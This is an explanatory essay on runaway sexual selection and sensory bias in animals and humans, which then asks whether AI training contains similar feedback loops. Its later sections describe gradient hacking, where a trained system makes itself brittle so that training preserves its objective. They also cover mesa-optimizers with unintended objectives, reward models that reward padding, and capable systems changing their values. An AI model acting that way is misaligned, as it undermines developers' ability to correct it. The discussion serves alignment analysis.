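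*Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs* (Phelps, Ryan and Rand, 2001) used the same approach and found what look like leftover preferences in living frogs. Females responded strongly to synthetic calls that resembled the reconstructed call of a recent ancestor. The reconstruction is the weak point because it depends on the calls of living species and on their family tree. Ron's work shows that testing a few more relatives can substantially change a conclusion about túngara ancestors. The ancestor's call also probably resembled the modern one, so females might respond to it because the two sound alike. The artificial histories help to exclude that explanation for the networks, but researchers can't vary the history of the frogs.

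In *Testing the assumptions of the sensory bias model*, Fuller used a network to test the sensory-bias idea by selecting for a preference for red food over yellow or blue food, then checking whether the simulated females also came to prefer red males. Small effects appeared under some conditions but not others. In *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, Fuller (2009) concluded that selection on feeding may affect the initial mate preference but did not constrain how food and mate preferences evolved together. This agrees with the equation above and counts against treating a food preference as the lasting cause of a mate preference.

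### Recognising a partner

If recognising mates produces biases, some ornaments may exist mainly because they make their bearers recognisable. Takeuchi and Muramatsu (2026) propose something of this kind in *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*. They argue that a butterfly has one internal template for a sexual partner and another for a hazard, and that it courts or flees according to how closely something matches each, rather than sorting other animals into males, females and other species.

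Takeuchi and Muramatsu list 31 tests in which researchers presented butterflies with specimens or models of both sexes. The butterflies responded more strongly to the opposite sex in 24 tests, equally to both in five, and more strongly to their own sex in two. The majority result could mean that butterflies can tell the sexes apart, as biologists have usually concluded, or that males simply regard other males as unattractive mates. In one swallowtail species, *Graphium sarpedon*, males tried to mate with 28 of 32 dead females and 20 of 31 dead males. In the two species that responded more strongly to their own sex, the males' colourful wings may be an exaggerated version of what males look for in a female, like the long tails in Enquist and Arak's simulation.

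Takeuchi and Muramatsu say their proposal also offers a simple explanation for conspicuous sexual traits, presumably because a distinctive animal matches the partner template better. The ornament would then save both sexes time and prevent mistakes without indicating quality. Almost any distinctive mark would do, so its form could be an accident even though having one was useful. But the evidence has little bearing on this, because the responding butterfly was a male in 29 of the 31 tests, and in most species with ornamented males the template that matters is the females'.

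### Preferences copied from other females

Animals can also learn preferences by watching one another. *Song Preference in Female and Juvenile Songbirds* describes how experience strongly influences which songs a bird prefers, and can do so throughout life. In *Inferred Attractiveness* (2023), DuVal, Fitzpatrick and colleagues proposed that young females learn what to like by inferring, often wrongly, what attracts older females to the males they choose. They cite meta-analyses in which females who had watched another female choose a male were on average 2.7 to 2.8 times more likely to choose him or a similar male.

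Suppose an older female likes red plumage and mates with the reddest male, who also has a long tail. If other males are also fairly red but none has a long tail, a young female watching may conclude that the older one chose him for his tail. She and others like her then choose long-tailed males, whose sons have long tails too. Once most males have long tails, a long tail no longer makes a chosen male stand out, and the next young females come to prefer some other trait.

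In the model, males have two traits, each with two forms. First-year females watch second- and third-year females choose, and each learns to prefer whichever of the chosen male's two forms is rarer in the population. If females' preferences are strong enough to counteract differences in survival, all four forms stay common. Females then differ in what they prefer, and their preferences shift indefinitely.

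If survival matters more than mating, females can appear to be choosing males for good genes. Suppose 70 per cent of males have the form of the first trait that helps them survive, and 90 per cent have the helpful form of the second. If the traits are independent, 63 per cent have both. When a young female sees one of these males chosen, she learns to prefer the helpful form of the first trait, because it is the rarer of his two. Most females can therefore end up preferring a trait that helps males survive, even though none of them assessed the males' health.

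DuVal and colleagues cite experiments that support each assumption, but the shifting tastes come only from the simulation. The model also assumes that every female uses the same learning rule and that using it does not reduce her fitness, so it does not explain why the rule would persist. DuVal and colleagues suggest that the rule may be part of a general habit of using information from others, which some animals do when choosing food or nest sites. The rule would then be a by-product too, although what females like at any moment would depend on recent events in the population.

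### Less arbitrary, or more?

Someone who understood a female's senses well enough might be able to predict what sort of ornament would attract her before any male had it. That would make the outcome less arbitrary than drift along Lande's line of equilibria, even if she could learn nothing useful about a male from his ornament.

The outcome is more predictable when many kinds of animals share the same biases. UT Austin's *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011) reports that female túngara frogs have trouble noticing further elaboration in males' calls, and that the bats that hunt the males have a similar limit. Frogs and bats are only distantly related and listen for different reasons, so the limit may come from a general feature of how nervous systems compare sounds.

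Crickets may share a more specific bias, a preference for songs made up mostly of silence. Their nerve cells respond less and less as a tone continues, probably to save energy or to cope with changes in loudness. According to *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition*, the preference is a side effect of this and could limit the variety of songs across a whole group of species. Katydids, relatives of crickets, seem to have avoided the bias.

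Preferences also vary among fish related to guppies. Rodd and colleagues cite an experiment in which females of two species preferred males with a new orange patch on the dorsal fin, even though one of the patches was a tumour. Females of another species, *Poecilia picta*, showed no preference for orange, although their own males have orange spots. In *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, Endler and Basolo (1998) reject the idea that biases stay fixed, because senses differ between populations, and nervous systems keep evolving as the environment changes. Predicting a preference therefore requires knowing both the kind of animal and the history of its population's environment.

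Even a shared sensory bias leaves much about the ornament undetermined. A male swordtail can satisfy females' preference for length with a sword or a bigger body, and a female túngara frog will accept a chuck at the wrong pitch. Which acceptable ornament a population evolves may depend on which mutation appears first. Sensory bias therefore makes the general direction of a preference more predictable than the resulting ornament.

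A harmful response may also last because its benefits elsewhere can outweigh the harm. Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* gives the example of male orchid bees that try to mate with orchids. Female bees are hard to find, so a male who is sometimes fooled by a flower may do better than one so cautious that he misses real females. The useless behaviour can persist without runaway selection, but only as a side effect of an eagerness that helps the bee overall. If males could learn to tell orchids from females without any drawback, selection would favour the ones that did.

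## Did human tastes and values evolve this way?

A peahen's preference for long trains is far from what people usually mean by a value. Humans are the obvious species to study for a connection between mate preferences and values, because they choose mates and also make art, follow moral rules and pursue long-term aims. If mate choice produced any of these behaviors, the Fisher process might have influenced goals that have little to do with courtship.

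Mate choice could influence a value in two ways. The value can be a mate preference, such as an attraction to generous people, which is similar to a peahen's preference for trains. It can also be the ornament, as generosity is when it attracts mates. Unlike a peacock's train, generosity involves a goal, helping others, so selection for this ornament would change what people want.

### Miller's two theories

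The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed in his 1993 doctoral thesis that runaway selection drove the evolution of the human brain. As Miller recounts in *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, he supposed that ancestral females happened to prefer creative, intelligent males. Such males would have had more mates, and their children would have inherited both the talent and the taste for it. This might explain how brains tripled in size in two million years, and why people show off their wit when they court.

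Miller later rejected this theory because men and women are too alike. If females had chosen among displaying males, men should have much larger brains and more creative intelligence than women. After correcting for body size, men's brains are only about 100 cubic centimetres larger, and Miller sees no sex difference in the general ability that underlies IQ scores.

This objection doesn't rule out every kind of runaway. In Lande and Arnold's model, when the same genes control an ornament in both sexes, females at first evolve it nearly as fast as males. Both men and women are also choosy about long-term partners, so each sex could have driven the evolution of the other's ornaments. Miller himself still thinks runaway selection probably contributed something to the human mind.

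In *The Mating Mind* (2000), Miller relies mostly on good genes rather than runaway selection. About half of a person's genes affect how the brain grows, so harmful mutations in any of them may affect how well it works. The brain also uses over 25 per cent of an adult's energy, despite being only 2 per cent of body weight, so a sick or starving person would struggle to keep it working well. Miller calls traits that reveal a person's genetic quality and health fitness indicators, and he thinks art, language, humour and morality all attract partners in this way.

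Miller compares art to the bowers of male bowerbirds, decorated structures that females inspect before they choose a mate. He argues that people in most cultures judge art largely by the skill and rare materials that went into it, so they can learn something about the maker from a beautiful object. He estimates that our ancestors each spoke about a million words to a partner before conceiving a child, which gave both of them ample opportunity to reject a dull talker. The average person knows about 60,000 words, yet Basic English, a simplified version of the language, needs only 850. Miller concludes that most of the others serve to advertise intelligence. In his view, humour shows creativity, which tends to go with intelligence, and morality is attractive because generosity uses resources that only people in good condition can spare in large amounts.

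If Miller is right, people who choose witty or generous partners tend to have healthier children, so these tastes aren't wholly arbitrary. Chance could still have partly decided which tastes evolved. A skilled person might show the same skill by carving or by singing, and Miller says sexual selection can favour almost any degree of generosity, just as it can favour almost any length of tail. But he also thinks competition between groups favoured groups whose displays helped their members. Chance may have decided which displays a group started with, but groups with purely wasteful displays would have tended to lose out.

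Miller accepts that the evidence for his theory is patchy, and that he may have underrated other uses of language and intelligence, such as teaching children and trading. To support his account of morality, he cites a 1989 survey by David Buss in which kindness was the most desired trait in a partner across all 37 cultures. The philosopher Chris Haufe (2007), in *Sexual selection and mate choice in evolutionary psychology*, criticises Buss for using the survey to explain why women prefer reliable men, because Buss had data on the preferences of 10,047 people but not on whether people with those preferences had more children. The same criticism applies to the preference for kindness.

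### Could anyone recognise a past runaway?

Miller also saw evidence for a runaway in how greatly ornaments differ between closely related species. No two species of bowerbird build the same style of bower, for example, and the human mind is similarly unusual among primates. Haufe replies that other theories of sexual selection also explain this variety. Alan Grafen designed his 1990 model of costly signals to account for it without a runaway.

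Miller argued against a runaway as the explanation for human brain size because brains grew steadily larger, whereas a runaway has no built-in tendency towards larger ornaments. Haufe answers that a process with no preferred direction can still go in one direction for a long time. A runaway in Lande's model does this once it is under way. We would therefore expect steady growth both from a runaway that happened to start towards larger brains and from selection for intelligence because it was useful.

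The two also disagree about whether a bad preference can last. Miller suspected that evolution would quickly eliminate any bias that led animals to choose less fit mates. Haufe points to Kirkpatrick's model, in which a preference for males that survive poorly can persist even after some females begin to prefer better survivors. But such males aren't necessarily less fit overall, since they may mate more often. Haufe's reply also relies on a model in which choosing doesn't reduce a female's fitness. When the worked example includes the small reduction in fitness from choosing, an arbitrary preference does fade, but it takes about 7,000 generations to halve. In humans that would be about 175,000 years, so Miller may be right that such a preference would disappear but wrong about how quickly.

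Haufe concludes that biologists have little hope of recognising past runaway selection from its results, because the process could have produced almost any trait. A claim about one trait is easier to test if it also predicts what people prefer today.

### A runaway hypothesis for blue eyes

The psychologist Paola Bressan makes a claim of this kind in *Why humans evolved blue eyes* (2025). The mutation behind blue eyes, which reduces dark pigment in the iris, arose once, more than 14,000 years ago. Its frequency in northern Europe is now 70 to 95 per cent. Genetic studies suggest that selection favoured it, even though pale eyes protect the retina less well and carry a higher risk of some eye diseases.

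Bressan proposes that people already liked the colour blue, and that those who especially liked blue eyes tended to have children with blue-eyed partners. The children then acquired both the eye colour and the preference, as in Fisher's argument. She also proposes a second feedback, through fathers' care for children. Blue eyes usually require two copies of the mutation, so two blue-eyed parents almost never have a brown-eyed child. If a blue-eyed man with a blue-eyed partner gave more care to blue-eyed children, he would therefore mostly be helping his own.

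| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Blue eyes make a face more attractive than brown eyes do | Supported in ratings by 571 men and 512 women |
| The preference for light eyes is stronger for brief affairs than for lasting relationships | Supported in both sexes |
| Light-eyed people prefer light eyes more than dark-eyed people do | Supported in both sexes |
| Light-eyed men are more jealous of light-eyed rivals than of dark-eyed ones | Supported in a study of over 1,000 men |
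| In a long-term partner, blue-eyed men favour blue eyes over green more than green-eyed men do | Supported in 190 blue-eyed and 236 green-eyed men |
| People who think themselves attractive prefer light eyes more strongly | Supported, but with a correlation of only 0.07 |
| Blue-eyed men prefer children's faces with blue eyes to the same faces with brown eyes | Untested |

Bressan offers the last prediction as a critical test, meaning that a negative result would count against the hypothesis. Most of the support for the other predictions comes from her own studies, in which people, many from northern Italy, judged photographs with retouched eyes. She tested the predictions about green eyes and self-rated attractiveness on data she had already collected, so those results still need independent replication.

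The results also describe present tastes, which may not be the tastes that spread the mutation. As with Buss's survey, they don't show that people with a given preference had more children. One rival explanation is that pale eyes let in more light and so protected northern Europeans from winter depression, but Bressan objects that there is no sign that winter depression led people to have fewer children. Another is that people found rare eye colours attractive, but green eyes are rarer than blue ones and the genes associated with green eyes show no comparable sign of selection.

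Even if the hypothesis is correct, it may not involve a genetic link between ornament and preference. Women with light-eyed fathers tend to prefer light-eyed men, and Bressan thinks they more likely learned this preference from their fathers' faces than inherited it. Learned preferences can spread together with an ornament, so the process could still work. But it would resemble Kirkpatrick's model more than Lande's, because blue eyes became more common rather than progressively bluer.

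The preference is not clearly arbitrary either. Bressan suggests that people may like blue because it is the colour of clear skies and clean water, which would make the outcome less accidental. The preference may also benefit blue-eyed men by helping them direct their care to their own children.

### Do attractive traits indicate health?

Evolutionary psychologists have usually assumed that people find certain faces and bodies attractive because they indicate health or good genes. Davis and Arnocky propose starting from Prum's null model instead and accepting such explanations only when the evidence supports them.

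Studies of whether facial masculinity and height reflect immune health have had mixed results. Men with more masculine faces reported fewer respiratory illnesses in one study, but another found no link between facial masculinity and immune responses in saliva. Taller men responded more strongly to a hepatitis B vaccine, but only up to a height of about six feet. In a population exposed to many infections, people with higher levels of immune markers were shorter for their age, perhaps because fighting disease had used up energy needed for growth.

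Studies of overall attractiveness also conflict. *What Does Women's Facial Attractiveness Signal?* reports that several studies found fewer past health problems in women with attractive faces, but that others, many considerably larger, did not. *Is the human face a biomarker of health?* cites a correlation of 0.43 between attractiveness and the strength of an antibody response. *Attractive and healthy-looking male faces do not show higher immunoreactivity* reports no positive link between men's attractiveness and immune response, but describes a South African study that found one.

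Even if attractiveness were linked to health, it wouldn't necessarily be linked to good genes. *Do lifestyle and hormonal variables explain links between health and facial attractiveness?* cites a finding that men's attractiveness was related to their family's social and economic position in childhood. A well-fed child might grow into a healthier and better-looking adult without having better genes to pass on.

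These weak and conflicting results are a good reason to stop treating beauty as a sign of health, but they are poor evidence for the Fisher process. An attractive face might indicate youth or fertility even if it is unrelated to immunity. Lande's model also assumes that males contribute only sperm, whereas many human fathers help to raise their children, so a woman's preference can benefit her directly. Davis and Arnocky think that differences between cultures in the preference for masculine faces fit the Fisher process better than the health theory, but people could also learn such preferences from those around them.

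### The moral sense of bees

Darwin thought that moral values might vary with a species' way of life. In *The Descent of Man*, he wrote that if people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

Darwin suggested that if humans were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a duty to kill their brothers. Worker bees get rid of the males when the colony no longer needs them for mating, which saves food for the winter, so someone who understood life in a hive could have predicted this duty. Although Darwin introduced the example by observing that different animals have a sense of beauty but admire very different things, which makes moral values sound as variable as tastes in plumage,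 the example suggests that different conditions would produce different moral senses. The Fisher process can produce different preferences even under the same conditions.

If living like bees would have given people different moral beliefs, they may wonder why they should trust the beliefs they have. Philosophers have developed this worry into evolutionary debunking arguments. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains them with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so we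 aren't justified in holding them.

Some versions of the argument apply only to certain values, such as selfishness or the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, while others apply to all of morality. Dale and Saad think this matters for AI because developers have to decide which values a system should act on, and because a capable system might change its values after encountering such an argument. They also call the arguments extremely controversial. One objection is that the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. Another is that moral truths depend on human attitudes, so evolution could hardly have led us away from them, though Dale and Saad doubt that this solves the problem.

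Debunking arguments can rely on ordinary natural selection instead of runaway selection. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, so the value people place on such care is neither useless nor an accident of history. A debunking argument against all moral values would still include it. Miller's later theory raises a similar doubt about beliefs. He suggests that an ideology can attract partners by revealing character and intelligence, so sexual selection might favour attractive beliefs over accurate ones.

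Runaway selection would make one defence of our values harder. Someone might argue that cooperation really is good, and that selection led us to see this because cooperation also helped our ancestors survive. That argument wouldn't work for a value that spread only because people found it attractive. But nobody has shown that any human moral value spread this way, and even Miller thinks generosity became attractive because it signalled good condition.

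## Is runaway selection a case of an optimizer settling on an arbitrary goal?

The argument from runaway selection to the goals of machines begins by treating selection as an optimization process. This description suits a bird's wing, because the aerodynamic requirements stay much the same from one generation to the next. But the criterion for a peacock's train is what peahens like, and their preferences also evolve.

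### Selection without improvement

The example with invented numbers used against Wallace's dilemma shows the difference this makes. In that example, ornamented males survive less often than plain ones but sire twice as many young if they live to breed. Suppose 100 males hatch each year and the females raise 320 young in total, whoever the fathers are.

When every male is plain, 80 of 100 survive and sire four young each, an average of 3.2 per male hatched. The first ornamented males average 4.8, so the ornament spreads. Once every male has it, only 60 survive, and they sire the same total of 320 young. The average returns to 3.2, but twice as many males die before breeding.

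Selection favoured the ornamented males because they left more young than their rivals, but the average number of young in the population did not rise. Selection would have raised that average if the number of young each kind of male left had not depended on what the other males did.

Even without mate choice, genes can outcompete their rivals without improving the organism. In *Genes did misalignment first*, Holly Elmore gives the example of the t haplotype, a block of genes in mice that poisons sperm lacking it. Sperm that carry the block swim badly, but they have fewer competitors, so the block spreads even though it makes the mice less fit.

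In runaway selection, the traits being selected change the criterion that selects them. In any one generation, ornaments move towards the size that currently gives the best combination of survival and matings. The preference moves with them, because genes for the ornament and genes for the preference tend to occur together.

We can still describe a population in Lande's model as maximizing a quantity, but the quantity depends on where the population started and how its genes are linked. In the worked example with B at 0.01, a population that starts with ordinary tails and a preference of 0.2 moves as if it were maximizing 0.2z − 0.01z², which is highest at an ornament of 10. If the preference starts at 0.1, the formula becomes 0.1z − 0.01z², which is highest at 5. With B at 0.03 and a starting preference of 0.2, it is 0.2z + 0.01z², which has no highest point in the direction the population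 is moving. The formula therefore summarizes a path and does not give selection a goal.

### Is the peahen making a mistake?

If males are popular only because they are popular, it is hard to find an error in any one female's choice, even though it seems that something must have gone wrong.

Suppose a peahen wanted only to have as many grandchildren as possible. While long trains are still spreading, the sons of a long-trained male leave more young than average, so she should choose him. On the line of equilibria, she would gain nothing by switching to plainer males. Fewer sons would die if all the females gave up the preference together, but if one female gave it up alone, her sons would attract fewer mates.

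If a female should choose males for their "real" fitness, leaving out any success that comes from being preferred, it is unclear what to leave out. A male who never looks for females has no young, so the effort of finding them must count as real. Building a nest or bringing food presumably counts too, although both may also help to win a female over. Even a display might count if it takes little effort and shows her how healthy he is. There is no clear boundary between winning mates and the rest of life, because survival affects fitness only through the young that survivors have. If every female did choose by real fitness, it would become the same as ordinary fitness, since the males who scored well on it would also get the matings.

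We could instead judge the outcome by what is good for the group. Ornaments mostly decide which male gets which mating, so a group that allocated matings without them would save resources and might outgrow its neighbours. But this standard also counts against every other contest within a species, including those that don't depend on female preference as ornaments do. A stag that kills a rival, for example, removes him from the competition whatever females think of antlers.

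The group standard doesn't always pick out a single best arrangement, either. One gene might give its bearers a green beard and make them attack anyone without one, while another does the same with blue beards. Whichever gene is common will defeat a few newcomers carrying the other, so either could count as best once it is established. And if groups themselves could choose partners and reproduce sexually, a runaway could start among the groups.

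To call runaway selection a failure, we have to bring in a standard such as male survival or the number of young a population can raise. There may be good reasons to care about either, but neither was a goal of selection. AI developers do intend a particular result, so it is easier to say when they have missed it.

### The process and the animal

The answer depends on what is supposed to have the arbitrary goal. Selection is a difference in how many offspring animals leave, and it has no preference for long trains or anything else. Elmore points out that natural selection, unlike gradient descent, doesn't even estimate which direction would be an improvement before each step.

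A peahen's preference leads her to mate with one male rather than another. She need not be trying to have attractive sons, and she is certainly not trying to lengthen the trains of her species, so the train length that a population ends up with is nobody's goal.

The peahen's preference is the best candidate for an arbitrary goal, but she only uses it to choose among a few males. Bostrom's final goals belong to agents that find means to their ends. Runaway selection could explain which male she chooses, but that wouldn't imply that she would make any effort to bring more such males into existence.

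### Is it gradient hacking?

The post *Gradient hacking* describes the term's original meaning, in which a trained system with its own objective deliberately acts to make gradient descent change it in a particular way. For example, the system might make itself more brittle, so that its performance collapses whenever training alters its objective. Training would then tend to preserve that objective.

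Kidd likens this kind of artificial penalty to runaway selection. A peacock with a smaller tail would be more agile and use less energy, but females would reject him, so selection cannot reach smaller tails by small steps. The resemblance ends there, because peahens are not trying to protect their preference when they reject small-tailed males.

Elmore thinks that genes like the t haplotype are a closer match for one form of gradient hacking, in which parts of a network survive because they resist being rewritten. Such genes change their own odds of getting into the next generation, whereas a gene for preferring long trains has the usual odds and becomes more common only when females choose males who happen to carry it.

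Kidd also compares the peacock's situation to a local optimum, a point where every small change makes things worse although a better solution exists further away. The comparison doesn't quite fit Lande's model, where a population can drift along the line of equilibria to a different taste without passing through a worse state.

Kidd concludes that in AI, the outer process should exert more pressure than whatever it has produced inside the system. For peacocks, this would mean predators or food shortages severe enough to make any excess plumage a disadvantage. We can try this in the worked example by halving ω² from 25 to 12.5, which doubles the strength of selection for survival.

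| B | Final ornament, ω² = 25 | Final ornament, ω² = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.03 | None: runaway | 10 |

Stronger selection for survival shrinks the ornament in the stable case and stops the runaway in the unstable one. But even once the runaway has stopped, the average male is less than 2 per cent as likely to survive as a male at the survival optimum. The final ornament still depends on the starting preference, so the outcome is no less arbitrary.

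### Where the positive feedback comes from

A commenter on Kidd's post doubted that a runaway could happen. Suppose that a trait value of 0 is best for survival and that females have come to favour males at 0.5. A female who cared only about having attractive sons should also choose 0.5, which would leave the preference unchanged. Since her sons also have to survive, she should choose a male slightly below 0.5. If every generation chooses this way, negative feedback should shrink the preference back towards 0.

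A reply suggested that a strong preference might have enough momentum to continue for several generations after becoming harmful. Lande's model gives a better answer because the preference in it changes through its genetic link with the ornament, without females working out which choice is best. When B/G is above Lande's threshold, the preference grows by more than is needed to offset the extra deaths, which creates positive feedback.

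The commenter was nearly right about the example, though. Females who favour a value of 0.5 have an absolute preference, and Xu and colleagues found that such preferences never run away under weak selection if their strength is fixed.

But even without a runaway, the preference need not return to 0. On the line of equilibria, the males who survive to breed are slightly less ornamented, on average, than the males who hatched. A female with the average preference offsets this by favouring the more ornamented survivors. Her sons therefore have ornaments of average size, which at equilibrium gives them the best combined prospects of survival and mating. A female with a weaker preference would have plainer sons with slightly worse prospects.

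The pull towards 0 that the commenter expected does appear once choosing has a cost, though in the worked example it is very weak.

### Is sexual selection a mesa-optimizer?

A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimization process. It searches for options that score well on some objective, and AI researchers worry that training could produce one whose objective differs from the standard used to train it. Elmore counts the human mind as an example. Natural selection produced it, but people pursue aims such as sex that no longer reliably lead to children.

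A bolder version of the comparison treats sexual selection as the mesa-optimizer. On this account, natural selection by death happened to produce mate choice, which was a faster way to adapt. Each generation's matings produce the rivals and suitors that the next generation faces, so a species creates its own tests, as a game-playing program does when it trains against copies of itself. Sexual selection then became the stronger force and took animals in its own direction, towards endless contests with members of their own species.

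The comparison with self-play is useful because it describes a self-referential target. But sexual selection is not a system that natural selection built. Biologists use "sexual selection" for differences in reproduction that arise through mating and "natural selection" for those that arise through survival, and both act on the same genes at the same time. Nothing in a population represents an objective for sexual selection and searches for ways to achieve it. Natural selection did help to build the female's nervous system, and she performs a very simple kind of search when she compares a few males, so the term "optimizer" fits her better than it fits sexual selection.

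It is also doubtful that choosing mates speeds up adaptation in general. A program that plays against itself gets better at a game whose rules stay the same, but if females prefer a useless ornament, males get better only at pleasing females, and what pleases females can change. The argument for faster adaptation relies on an imagined contest between card-playing programs that copy themselves and others that choose mates, and we can't know which would win just by imagining it.

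### Populations that wander

Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, simulated a population of 100 animals whose mate preferences could change direction. Each animal had two traits, such as antenna length and wing greenness, so it could be plotted as a point on a map. When choosing a mate, an animal preferred partners some distance from its own parent on this map, in a direction it had inherited, for example towards longer antennae and greener wings. A population can never fully satisfy such preferences, because the preferred traits shift whenever the population's own traits do.

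In the first simulation, survival played no part. Miller and Todd placed the population in the middle of the map with every preference pointing north-east, and the population moved that way. Around generation 200 the preferences began to turn north, and by generation 250 they were turning west, with the population changing direction as they did.

Miller and Todd then added natural selection, making the south-west corner of the map the best place for survival and the north-east corner the worst. They again started the preferences pointing north-east. The population moved the wrong way for about a dozen generations, then turned round and reached the south-west corner after about 200 generations. By then the preferences pointed there too.

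The population did not stay in the corner. By generation 378 the preferences pointed in all directions, by about generation 400 most pointed north, and by generation 450 the population had moved well away. In another run, the preferences pointed south-west from the beginning. That population reached the corner within 50 generations, but it eventually left as well.

Over tens of generations, the traits usually followed the preferences, which supports the view that selection optimizes something in the short run. Miller and Todd argue that this is adaptation in the full sense, because an ornament is adapted to the eyes of potential mates just as camouflage is adapted to the eyes of predators. Over hundreds of generations, however, the population was not heading anywhere in particular. Miller and Todd attribute this to the lack of a stable landscape outside the population when survival plays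 no part. Their later runs show that a stable peak for survival may not be enough to hold a population in place.

The simulation's setup encouraged wandering. Miller and Todd gave the preferences a minimum strength, so the animals could not evolve to be indifferent, as they would tend to if choosing reduced their number of young. A chooser could also reject hundreds of partners without having fewer young. Chance has large effects in a population of only 100, so a larger one would probably change direction more slowly.

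### When an arbitrary preference helps

A preference that carries no information may still be useful to a population. Miller and Todd suggested that such preferences could help engineers who use simulated evolution to design things, by making the search explore more widely, but they had not yet tested this.

In *On Sexual Selection*, Bull (2021) found a different kind of benefit. In Bull's simulations, the effect of each gene depends on other genes in the same animal and on genes in the opposite sex. More dependence within the animal makes the fitness landscape more rugged, with many separate peaks where a population can get stuck. When the sexes depend more on each other, a change in either one disturbs the other.

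Bull gave the females a random list of preferred gene versions and made a male's success depend partly on how well he matched it. In some runs, males also had such a list for females. After 20,000 generations, Bull compared the populations' fitness with that of populations that had no mate choice. The table gives the results for weak and strong dependence between the sexes. A shorter account, *On the Emergence of Intersexual Selection*, reports the same results.

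| Genes in each genome | Who chooses | Weak dependence between the sexes | Strong dependence between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Females | Choice lowers fitness | Choice raises fitness, except on the most rugged landscapes |
| 20 | Both sexes | Choice lowers fitness | Choice raises fitness, except on the smoothest landscapes |
| 100 | Females | No benefit | No benefit |
| 100 | Both sexes | Choice lowers fitness | Choice raises fitness, except on the smoothest landscapes |

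Bull's explanation is that a steady preference restricts how the males can change, so the females have a more stable situation to adapt to. The benefit faded when Bull changed the list more often.

This shows that a preference with arbitrary content doesn't have to make a population worse off. It is weak evidence about runaway selection, though, because the lists did not evolve in response to the other sex. A preference in the simulations helped by staying the same, whereas in a runaway it keeps changing.

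### What "fixed" and "contingent" can mean

Saying that evolution has fixed an arbitrary preference might mean several things. Geneticists call a gene fixed when every member of the population carries it. A preference can be fixed in this sense simply because no alternative exists, and a new mutation could start to change it.

In a stronger sense, settling on a preference means that the population would return to it after a disturbance. On Lande's line of equilibria, a different history would have produced a different preference, but nothing returns the population to the same preference once it is disturbed. The biased mutation described earlier does return it, but to a preference that doesn't depend on history.

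A preference could be both contingent and firmly held if several separate outcomes were stable, as with the green and blue beards. Honest signals might work this way. Once a blue spot has become the sign of a healthy male, a female who looks for purple stripes will find no males with them. But only the form of the signal is arbitrary in this case, because the signal does indicate health.

How long a preference lasts also depends on whether we are considering the population or the individual animal. A preference that drifts over thousands of generations can stay the same throughout one peahen's life, so she may have a settled preference even if selection never produced a stable one in the population.

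## Does the training of AI systems contain the same feedback?

In runaway selection, peahens' choice of mates changes what later peahens prefer. The equivalent in AI training would be a scoring rule that changes because of the outputs it favours. Ordinary training has no such loop, but one could form when developers train models on other models' outputs or use models as judges.

### How developers train a model

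A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Developers run the network on a huge collection of text, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it predicts each next word. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss:

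Δθ = −η∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size.

Lande's equation for the ornament, Δz = ½Gβ, resembles gradient descent because the ornament changes in proportion to a slope. But β depends on the female preference, which changes along with the ornament. A language model's predictions don't affect the text it is learning to predict, so its loss function stays the same throughout training.

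Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. The scores often come from a second network, called a reward model. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and train the reward model to predict which response people will prefer. It can then score far more responses than people could read.

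A reward model can learn preferences that nobody intended. If the responses people liked best also tended to be long, the reward model may give high scores to padding, and the language model will learn to pad. Training can exaggerate a useless trait in this way without any runaway. While the reward model stays fixed, the process is like the worked example with B at zero, where only the ornament evolves. Developers often penalise the language model for straying far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the padding much as predators limit a peacock's train.

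### Where a loop could form

Runaway selection needs a preference that passes from one round to the next, determines what gets copied, and changes when the favoured trait changes. In AI training, the preference is whatever standard is used to score the outputs.

| Type of training | Does the standard carry over to the next round? | Does it decide what gets copied? | Do the outputs change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
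| Predicting a fixed collection of text | Yes, unchanged | Yes, in the sense that it steers every step | No |
| Reinforcement learning from a fixed reward model | Yes, unchanged | Yes | No |
| Imitating the model's own best responses, chosen by a fixed judge | Yes, unchanged | Yes | No |
| Retraining the reward model on people's opinions of new responses | Partly | Yes | Only through what people see and come to like |
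| Letting the model judge responses for its own training or its successor's | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

When developers retrain a reward model on new responses, the old model has already influenced the responses people compare. If nearly every response now contains the same flourish, developers can't learn from the comparisons whether people like it, so the reward model can keep wrongly rewarding it. Something similar happened in the simulations by Veller and colleagues, where the preference stopped changing once every male had the ornament. This preserves a preference but doesn't strengthen it. A runaway would require people to like the flourish more as they saw more of it, and they might well get tired of it instead.

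The loop is tighter when one network both writes responses and judges them. Training the network on one input, *a*, also changes its output on another input, *b*. For a small step and a simple squared-error loss, the change is approximately

ηK(a, b)e

where *e* is the error on *a*, and K(a, b) measures how far the two outputs depend on the same parameters. K does the job that the genetic covariance B does in Lande's model, since it lets selection on one trait change another. But mate choice has to keep renewing B, whereas K exists because the network uses the same parameters for many tasks. It is closer to the shared genes that Roff suspected in his crickets.

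If practice at writing puns made the network rate puns more highly, the writing and the rating could reinforce each other. But K, which we would have to measure, could also be close to zero or negative. If it were negative, learning to write puns would make the network rate them lower.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an odd preference spread through training. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

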